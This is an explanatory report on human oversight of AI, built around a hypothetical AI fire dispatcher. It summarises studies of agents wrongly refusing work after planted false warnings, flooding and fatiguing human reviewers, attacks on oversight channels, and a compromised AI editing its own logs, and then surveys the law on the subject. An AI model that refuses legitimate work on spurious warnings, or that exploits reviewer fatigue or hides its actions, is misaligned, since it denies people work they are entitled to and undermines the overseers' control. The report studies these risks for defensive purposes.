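Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, measured how easily a false warning can stop an AI agent from doing its job. The tasks came from AgentAbstain, a benchmark of paired workplace tasks in which the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. Xiao used the first kind and added a made-up notice to text that an outsider could have written, such as the body of a document. Xiao left the official records unaltered, so the agent should still have done the work, after a check if necessary.

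The false warning reached the agent in 51 of 63 task pairs. In the other 12, the software discarded it before the agent could read it. Three models did the 51 tasks with ordinary instructions and again with instructions to put caution first. A wrongful refusal here means the model completed the task without the false warning but not with it.

| Model | Wrongful refusals, ordinary instructions | Wrongful refusals, caution first | Tasks completed without a warning (ordinary, then caution first) |
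|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96%, 96% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98%, 90% |
| gpt-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88%, 71% |

The model that had been hardest to fool became the easiest to fool. An organisation that tested gemini-3-flash only on honest cases would have concluded that the cautious instructions had no drawbacks, because the model still completed 96% of the tasks that had no warning.

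The smaller rise for gpt-5.4 is partly misleading because the model failed more tasks under the cautious instructions even without a warning, and those failures can't count as wrongful refusals. The false warning stopped 21 of the 36 tasks it could still do under the cautious instructions (58%), compared with 14 of 45 under ordinary instructions (31%).

Alarming language may be part of the cause. In seven tasks, Xiao described a restriction the agent was supposed to respect, once as an urgent warning and once as plain facts. Deepseek-v4-pro held back every time it read the warning and never when it read the facts. The other two models showed the same tendency, but with so few tasks the differences could be chance, and the pattern wasn't consistent for publishing tasks. A dispatcher with this weakness might keep a crew outside because a liar sounds urgent, and ignore a calm caller who describes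 cracks spreading across the ceiling.

### Checking a warning against an official record

Xiao's remedy labels each piece of text by how far its source can be trusted. When a warning comes from a doubtful source, the agent looks for support in an official record or in the material itself before holding back. If it finds support, it stops and escalates. Otherwise, it carries on with the task.

This table shows how many of 15 document tasks the models completed despite a false warning:

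| Model | Ordinary instructions | Caution first | Source checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| gpt-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |

Source checking does much better than the cautious instructions, but much of that improvement comes from undoing the harm they cause. With source checking, deepseek-v4-pro succeeded on three more tasks than with ordinary instructions, gpt-5.4 on one more and gemini-3-flash on no more. On 16 publishing tasks, two of the three models did better with ordinary instructions than with source checking.

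Forging the label made little difference on the document tasks, apparently because the agents compared the warning with the official record. When Xiao changed the record itself, the models held back in 93% to 100% of cases. That was the correct response to the altered record, but anyone who can edit the record, as the Göttingen doctor could, can still stop the work.

An agent that discounts doubtful warnings might also discount a true one. In the publishing tasks that contained genuinely confidential material, the models disclosed it in 9 of 21 runs with ordinary instructions and in 6 of 21 with source checking. So source checking didn't clearly increase disclosure, but it didn't prevent it.

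The study has other limits. Xiao worked alone and ran most conditions once per task. Xiao also supplied the source labels, which a real service would have to work out and protect from forgery. gpt-5.4 judged whether the models, including itself, had completed the tasks.

For the AI dispatcher, a bigger problem is that no official record shows whether a floor is about to collapse. Suppose a neighbour reports cracks, nobody can confirm them yet, and the supervisor is busy. Using the figures from the earlier threshold example, carrying on is right only if more than nine in ten such warnings are false. Otherwise the crew should wait while someone checks. The service can shorten the wait by deciding beforehand who checks each kind of warning, such as the gas company for a leak and the officer on the street for cracks.

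### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco used traffic cones to exploit a conservative default in driverless taxis. The activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing how to disable a taxi by placing a cone on its hood (Taylor, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, 2023). The car turned on its hazard lights and stayed still until someone removed the cone (MPR News, *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars*, 2023). The group did this dozens of times over a few months to protest the city's use as a testing ground.

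The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* reports that Waymo called the protest vandalism and said the protesters misunderstood how its cars work. Neither Waymo nor Cruise answered questions about why the cones worked.

A self-driving car with an unexplained object on its hood has good reason to stop, but it then stays stopped until a person arrives. Placing a cone takes seconds and sending someone to remove it takes much longer, so a few people can immobilise many cars. A stopped car can also endanger others. MPR News reports that the police and fire departments had counted 55 incidents in six months in which self-driving cars, with or without cones on them, got in the way of rescue operations.

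Ziwen Wan, a researcher who studied open-source driving software, told MPR News that developers make it conservative because a safety violation would be so serious. As a result, he said, it can fail to drive normally even when the road is safe. His findings aren't specifically about Waymo's or Cruise's software.

*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) describes a way to search for this weakness before anyone exploits it. The tester adds objects that shouldn't make a car abandon its plan, judged by ordinary driving norms, and looks for cases where the software abandons it anyway. A fire service could test its dispatcher the same way, by adding a report that shouldn't matter, such as smoke in the next street, and checking that the crew still goes.

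### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, Waymo's cars showed that a cautious system can overload its remote staff even without an attacker. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The staff advise the car without taking control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

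Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and added to congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) also reports the congestion, describing videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

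Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a later filing to California's utilities regulator. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited the same data at a hearing in March.

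*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) describes the effect on rescuers. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The agency warns that the city's records aren't designed to measure the effects of driverless cars, and that those effects are hard to separate from the power cut's.

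SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at the hearing and explained that the surge in requests from its cars had delayed both its remote assistance and its answers on the hotline. Calls to that hotline could have got a car out of an ambulance's way.

Any one of these requests might have been sensible, but a single power outage made many cars uncertain at once. A company that staffs for average demand assumes that its cars will need help at different times. Waymo said it had set its confirmation rules early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a whole region as having no power, so that cars there ask less often.

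Marking a region replaces many small decisions with one large one, which saves time but makes a mistake more serious. It also doesn't clear cars that have already stopped. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis blocked others, and that such a jam is hard to clear if the company handles each car separately.

A storm could knock out smoke sensors across a district. The AI dispatcher would then send the supervisor a question about nearly every building, probably on a busy night. In San Francisco, the fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day. A manipulator could cause the same overload without a storm by making many sensors or reports look doubtful at once.

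### A model of a tiring reviewer

Even when a reviewer answers on time, her answers may get worse as the requests add up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with the formula

*r*(ℓ) = max(*r*_min, 1 − *s* × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here *r*(ℓ) is the chance that she stops a dangerous action, and ℓ is the number of reviews she has done so far. *C* is the number she can do before she begins to tire, *s* is how much reliability she loses with each further review, and *r*_min is her lowest possible reliability. Turan set *s* at 0.02 and *r*_min at 0.2. If *C* is 25, she stops every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews, but her chance of stopping one falls to 60% at the 45th review and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

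Turan combined this reviewer with 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as deleting files or releasing software, 83 of which Turan had labelled dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A guard program, using fixed rules and a language model, gave each action a risk score and escalated those above a limit. If the limit is high, dangerous actions go ahead without review, but if it is low, the reviewer gets so many actions that she tires and approves dangerous ones.

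| Reviews before she tires (*C*) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at the best share | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, asking the reviewer about every action makes the system less safe than asking her about roughly two thirds of them. But this is a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The percentages also come from a small, deliberately difficult set in which two thirds of the actions were dangerous. A fire service would hope for far fewer bad orders, so the best share to send for review could be quite different.

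In the model, an attacker could also wear a reviewer down by surrounding one bad action with many harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of harmless actions, adding 50 harmless actions gives the bad action a 40% chance of approval. If it escalates 26%, the bad action has no chance of approval until there are about 100 harmless ones, but its chance then rises to the same maximum of about 80%. Escalating fewer harmless actions therefore means the attacker has to add more of them, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

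### What workload does to real reviewers

The best data on how well people catch dangerous commands come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most approval requests in the company's coding tool, and justified the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the study replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

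Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment, so nothing of their own was at risk, and they didn't know which behaviour the study measured. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Some of those who had got through many requests may have been careless from the start.

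The decline fits Turan's assumption, but Turan's fresh reviewer catches everything, while Anthropic's testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Rest alone would only bring a similar supervisor's catch rate from 5% back to 17%. With the costs in the earlier threshold example, she isn't worth asking if she stops less than 16% of wrong assignments. A trained supervisor who is looking for bad orders should do better, but she would still need better information even if her workload were reduced.

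*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also found that fewer approval requests didn't mean better protection. 113 people without a software background supervised an AI agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. Another first set a rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

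The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The two arrangements differed in several ways, so the study can't show what caused the difference, and 18 actions may be too few to tire anyone. Still, giving a fire service supervisor fewer questions won't necessarily improve the answers.

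The size of the decision may also matter. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of the plans its tool proposes but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. Plans may need more correction, but people may also pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

Overload can also lead people to switch the safeguard off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that automatic approval contributed to 80. Users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. The sample includes only incidents, so it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

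Approvals given out of fatigue can also mislead a system that learns from them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the AI dispatcher learned from its supervisor's approvals, it could learn to stop asking her after a long night in which she kept clicking "approve" because she was tired.

### Attacks on the oversight process

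A manipulator can also target the supervisor, her equipment or her line to the dispatcher. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, argue in *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) that oversight itself gives attackers a new target. They treat oversight as a computer system and go through the standard ways such systems fail.

According to them, an attacker can feed the supervisor false information, cut her connection to the dispatcher, threaten her, bribe her or use her stolen login. Bad working conditions can also weaken her motivation, even without an attacker.

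A stolen login is especially dangerous because the system can't distinguish the thief from the supervisor. The log would show that the supervisor approved an order she never saw, which makes her even easier to blame. Ditz and colleagues also warn that a compromised AI system can hide what it did if it can edit its own logs.

Their recommended protections include encrypting communications, monitoring the network for intruders and filtering floods of traffic. They also recommend training supervisors to recognise deception and to report threats or bribes through a secure channel, and having an independent team regularly attack the whole arrangement. They call this list a minimum and didn't test how well it works. For a fire service, the independent team should test people as well as software, for instance by checking whether a caller who claims to be a senior officer can persuade the supervisor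 to release a crew.

### Protecting the supervisor's time

The service can limit how many separate reviews one source can trigger. If one phone makes 30 reports about a building, the supervisor should get one question with all 30 attached. A single limit for the whole city would be risky, because a manipulator could use it up before the real attack. The service should apply the default to requests above a limit, because approving them automatically would reward anyone who flooded it with requests.

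The supervisor should first see the orders that could do the most harm. If she reviewed them in order of suspicion, a manipulated order that looked ordinary would reach her last, when she is most tired. Stakes are harder to disguise when they depend on the type of order, such as an order to send a crew inside. But a serious order that can wait ten minutes may have to come after one that can't.

Crews need a channel to the supervisor that the dispatcher's questions can't block. San Francisco had a hotline, but the same surge slowed it. A separate radio channel with its own staff would let a firefighter report a failing floor while 40 routine questions wait.

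**Rotation.** Suppose a supervisor reviews 60 orders in a night and tires as in Turan's model with *C* at 25. If the bad orders are spread evenly, she misses about 21% of them, while two supervisors reviewing 30 each would miss about 1%. Real supervisors also miss things when they are fresh, so the actual gain would be smaller, and each handover takes time and may lose information. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes software that assigns cases based partly on each person's accumulated workload, and sets a minimum and a maximum share for each person. A minimum could help supervisors stay in practice.

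**Spare capacity.** A supervisor who is busy nearly all the time will answer late. If orders arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and she can review μ an hour, a standard queueing formula gives the average time until she has dealt with an order as

1 / (μ − λ)

If a supervisor can review 30 orders an hour, the average time for an order to be reviewed, including the wait, is 3 minutes when 10 orders arrive each hour, 12 minutes when 25 arrive, and a full hour when 29 arrive. At 30 or more, the queue keeps growing. The service should plan for its busiest nights by having a second trained supervisor on call, who starts when requests rise sharply, before the queue gets long.

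These measures work only if people can carry them out under pressure. A fire service could test this by replaying the calls from a past storm at full speed and planting bad orders near the end of the shift, when the supervisor is less alert than in the first hour.

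## What do current laws and official rules require?

Most official rules require that a person be able to intervene in a high-stakes AI decision, but few require a person to make it. None of the main rules sets a measurable standard for how well a reviewer must perform. The rules differ on whether a system must have a fallback, whether anyone must test it for manipulation, and who sets the threshold at which it stops acting alone.

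### Systems covered by the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems. The Act's list of these, reproduced in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that dispatch firefighters, police or medical aid, set dispatch priorities, or triage emergency patients. The AI dispatcher would therefore be high-risk if it were used in an EU city.

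The system would remain high-risk even if a supervisor approved every order. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft guidelines from the European Commission explain that human involvement doesn't affect the classification, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes the examples of a wildfire system that recommends where to send crews but leaves the decision to staff, and software that listens to emergency calls and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening condition. Seattle's fire department adopted something close to the emergency-call software.

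Software that only transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords isn't high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate the call. This may leave a gap when a fire service buys its transcription software separately. A trick that removes "top floor" from the transcript could mislead the dispatcher as much as a false report would, but the software wouldn't have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

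The Act leaves a much larger gap for military systems. *AI governance*, by the software company WunderGraph, notes that the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore doesn't cover AI used only to select military targets.

### Human oversight under Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

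None of this requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. An AI dispatcher that sends crews by itself could comply if the supervisor can monitor it properly and recall the crews.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though they don't have to use different sources of information. This two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The rule is the Act's strictest human check, but it covers only the identification of people, so an order to enter a burning building doesn't require the same approval.

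Article 14 deals with automation bias by requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since doctors with AI training still did worse when they saw wrong suggestions.

The overseer must also have a stop button or similar control that halts the system "in a safe state." Article 14 doesn't define "safe" for situations where every option endangers someone, such as a fire, so the provider and the fire service would have to choose the default themselves.

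### Faults and attacks under Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers "may" achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans," so a fallback is optional. The safe stop in Article 14 is closer to a required default, but someone has to press the button. Neither article specifies what must happen if the supervisor doesn't respond, whereas the new UN rules for driverless vehicles require the car to reach a safe state by itself.

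The article is stricter about attacks, requiring systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against corrupted training data, corrupted model components and inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but seems to cover it.

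It is less clear whether this covers false facts. If three callers lie about an empty building, the dispatcher may process their reports as designed, and a provider could argue that nobody exploited a vulnerability. "Unauthorised third parties" also poorly describes an insider such as the Göttingen doctor, who was entitled to make entries. The Act's general duty to manage foreseeable risks (Article 9) might cover both cases, but a fire service can't be sure its supplier has tested for them.

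Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before release against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Under Article 15, the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. So the company selling the dispatcher is the first to decide what error rate is acceptable, despite its conflict of interest. The law doesn't require the company to ask residents or firefighters how they would weigh a lost crew against a missed rescue.

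### Later dates and missing standards

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list, such as those for emergency dispatch. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. A triage tool could fall under either date, depending on whether it counts as a medical device.

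A system already in use on the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city fire service could install an AI dispatcher in November 2027 and run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before Articles 14 and 15 apply to it. A private ambulance company that did the same might never have to comply.

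The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates don't depend on the standards being ready. The dates had not changed as of early December 2026, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

The Omnibus also weakened a training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

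A provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act. The first such standard covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The standard on human oversight was still a draft in autumn 2026, and its public consultation ran until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It will provide requirements and guidance for every sector, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it seems unlikely to specify how many bad orders a fire supervisor should catch.

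The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and the Commission plans later guidelines on how to meet the requirements. In mid-November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the classification guidance as a draft.

This leaves much of the detail to standards committees that few people follow. On 27 November, EU Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency about how these bodies develop AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request matters here because the committees could in effect set the threshold for adequate oversight, if following their standards becomes the usual way to comply.

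Meanwhile, companies have to work from general wording. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) turned Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist with staff from a bank. They found that a company building on someone else's language model may lack the technical information it needs to show compliance, and that this can also make oversight harder for its customers. The maker of a dispatcher built on a bought-in model would have the same problem. If the model's developer won't disclose how it screened its training data, neither the maker nor the fire service can check that screening.

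Some countries have added their own penalties. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 introduced criminal penalties for certain failures to adopt required safeguards or human oversight for high-risk systems. The threat of prosecution makes it more urgent to define adequate oversight.

### US rules on autonomous weapons

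The US Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires the department to design such weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said no single level of judgment fits every situation. A commander could exercise that judgment when deciding where and for how long to activate a weapon that then selects targets itself.

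The directive is more specific than the EU Act about manipulation and fallbacks. It requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and its definition of failure includes spoofing, decoys and cyberattacks. If a weapon can't keep an engagement within the limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get input from an operator before continuing. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

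The directive binds the department but isn't a statute, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress. It covers only weapon systems, and it is doubtful that software such as Maven, which recommends targets to a commander, counts as one. The directive's tests might therefore not have applied in the case of the artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept", even though his approvals could lead to attacks.

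In early 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government wanted permission for all lawful uses. After Anthropic refused, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

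The company objected to autonomous weapons because it considered current models too unreliable, not because it thought a machine must never make such a decision. Its contract terms would have been stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons that pass review. A supplier may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, which is a reason to let it refuse some uses. But a contractual limit ends when the contract does, and the buyer can switch to a less cautious supplier.

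### Commitments on nuclear weapons

Nuclear launch is the clearest case of governments promising that a person will decide. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

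These are political commitments, so no court or inspector can enforce them, and a new government can replace a posture review. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 has more formal weight. Under the act, US policy is that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. But a statement of policy in a statute is weaker than a prohibition with penalties.

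The word "informing" in the American commitment matters because a manipulator who could make a false warning convincing wouldn't need to control the launch. But none of these commitments specifies how to test a warning system against false data or how much independent evidence a president should see.

### Approval at critical steps in Singapore

In January 2026, Singapore published a framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. According to an opinion piece in the Norwegian outlet Digi.no, the framework has people approve critical and irreversible steps instead of monitoring everything. It also limits what each agent can do and uses "watchdog agents" to report unusual behaviour.

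The AI dispatcher would need approval to order a crew into a building, but not to send a truck to the street. Like any rule based on the type of action, this one applies even when the AI is falsely confident. In rescue work, however, a decision to send nobody may not be recognized as a step, even though the residents' deaths are irreversible, so the service would have to list "no crew sent" among the critical steps.

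The framework is voluntary guidance. Organisations decide which steps are critical, so a company that finds approvals expensive can list only a few.

### Medical devices in the United States

In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pays particular attention to how AI changes after approval. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes the agency's guidance on *predetermined change control plans*. In such a plan, a manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining on new patient data, and explains how it will validate them and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

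An accepted plan could help against insiders who change the rules. Suppose an employee at the maker of a triage tool raises the risk score at which the tool alerts a nurse. The plan gives investigators a record of which changes the FDA expected and what tests should have come first, but it doesn't provide a fallback for the patient being triaged. A separate provision, section 524B of the US device law, addresses attacks by requiring makers of connected devices to plan for finding and fixing security flaws.

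US law also allows human review to be a reason for exempting software from device regulation, which EU law does not. Section 520(o) can exempt software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption makes sense if professionals review the recommendations this way, but if they accept nearly all of them, patients have neither an effective reviewer nor a regulated device, which is the false reassurance that Green warned about.

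### The rules compared

| Rule | Is it binding? | Must a person decide? | Must there be a fallback? | Must someone test for manipulation? | Who sets the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, except to confirm some biometric matches | A safe stop is required; fail-safe plans are optional | Resistance to attacks is required, but no particular test | The provider, within general legal limits |
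| US Directive 3000.09 | Within the department | Not for each attack | Yes, end the engagement or ask an operator | Yes, in realistic tests against adaptive adversaries | Commanders and senior officials |
| Nuclear commitments | Mostly political | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | No threshold, since a person always decides |
| Singapore's framework | No | At critical or irreversible steps | Limits on each agent, as advice | No duty; watchdog agents, as advice | The organisation using the agent |
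| US medical-device rules | The statute is; FDA guidance isn't | No, though review can exempt some software | Not in the change plan | Security plans for connected devices | The manufacturer, subject to FDA review |

Only the nuclear commitments always require a person to decide, and they have the weakest enforcement. The only rule that explicitly requires testing against an adapting opponent comes from the military, which expects to face such opponents. A fire service could run the same kind of test even if no law requires it.

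### Liability after a death

If a manipulated dispatcher sends a crew to its death, the families may sue for negligence. US courts sometimes assess negligence with the *Learned Hand formula*, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a screen that shows where each call came from would cost a fire service €40,000 a year and reduce the annual chance of a fatal wrong order from 2% to 1%. If a court puts the loss at €10 million, the screen prevents an expected loss of 1% × €10 million, or €100,000, and leaving it out is negligent. If it reduces the chance by only 0.2 percentage points, the benefit is €20,000 and leaving it out is not.

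Past incidents give some idea of *P* for accidental errors, but *P* for manipulation depends on whether anyone wants to attack. A service with no known attacks can therefore argue that *P* was close to zero. Htin proposes that organisations report failures and near-misses to a central database, which would weaken this argument because a service could no longer ignore attacks on other services.

Htin mainly objects that laws require a human overseer without ensuring that the overseer can do the job. He would hold an organisation negligent if it assigns a person to oversee a system without designing the work around human limits and training that person for the system's failures. He would also have courts presume a developer negligent when its system causes unexplained harm, unless the developer shows that it followed a recognised safety standard.

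This would move blame away from the supervisor, but some of the measures Htin favours have weak support. He suggests having people record their own reasoning before they see a system's score, but doctors who classified heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer did no better when the AI was failing. He also wants systems to display their uncertainty, but a manipulator can lower the uncertainty shown. If a court treated these measures as proof of reasonable care, it could protect organisations whose reviewers still miss most bad orders.

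The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for victims to sue manufacturers. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or caused the harm, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. The victim must still show that the defect or link is likely, although Htin describes the rule as shifting the burden to the developer. If someone dies because a caller lied to an AI dispatcher, the manufacturer may argue that the caller caused the death. The family would then have to argue that a dispatcher any caller can fool is defective.

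### A legal standard for reviewers

The EU AI Act requires a provider to declare its system's accuracy, but it does not require anyone to declare how many of the system's errors the human reviewer catches. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) complains that the law demands a competent overseer, but nobody explains how to provide one or enforce the requirement. A supervisor with a clear screen, a training certificate and a stop button could satisfy Article 14 on paper even if she approves nine out of ten bad orders.

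A numerical standard for oversight would expose a supervisor who fails to stop bad decisions. It would also let buyers compare systems and give courts a firmer basis for judgment than hindsight. The measurement is feasible, since researchers have repeatedly planted bad decisions and counted how many of them people stopped. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Experiments are needed to show that a supervisor presses the stop button at the right time, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

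But a single number is easy to get wrong. Suppose a law required supervisors to stop at least 70% of bad orders. A supervisor who blocks every order would pass, and nobody would be rescued. In the earlier burning-building example, reviewing is worth 6*a* − 8*b*, where *a* is the share of good orders the supervisor approves and *b* the share of bad ones. A supervisor who approves 30% of the bad orders and only 35% of the good ones would also pass, but her reviewing is worth 2.1 − 2.4 = −0.3, which is worse than keeping every crew outside. The standard would also need to limit the share of good orders blocked. The right pair of limits depends on how much harm each error does, so a fire service and a transplant centre would need different ones.

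Small organisations would also struggle to prove that they comply. A supervisor would have to stop 78 of 100 planted bad orders, or 18 of 20, to show with 95% confidence that her true rate of stopping them is above 70%. A good supervisor who stops 80% on average would fail the 20-order test about four times in five. A service could pool results from several supervisors, but the average might hide one who approves everything.

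An organisation could also pass the test by planting obvious errors, and results from last year's attacks are weak evidence of how well a supervisor would catch a new one. If the law penalised individual supervisors for low scores, a supervisor could be blamed for missing evidence that her screen did not show.

These objections are good reasons not to write one pass mark into a general law such as the AI Act, but reviewers should still be tested. Lawmakers could require each organisation to measure both error rates before it relies on human review, repeat the test regularly, include cases with falsified evidence, and give the results to a regulator. An independent team should choose the cases so that the organisation can't make them easy. Once regulators have comparable results, they could set limits for each sector and apply any penalty to the organisation that designed the work.
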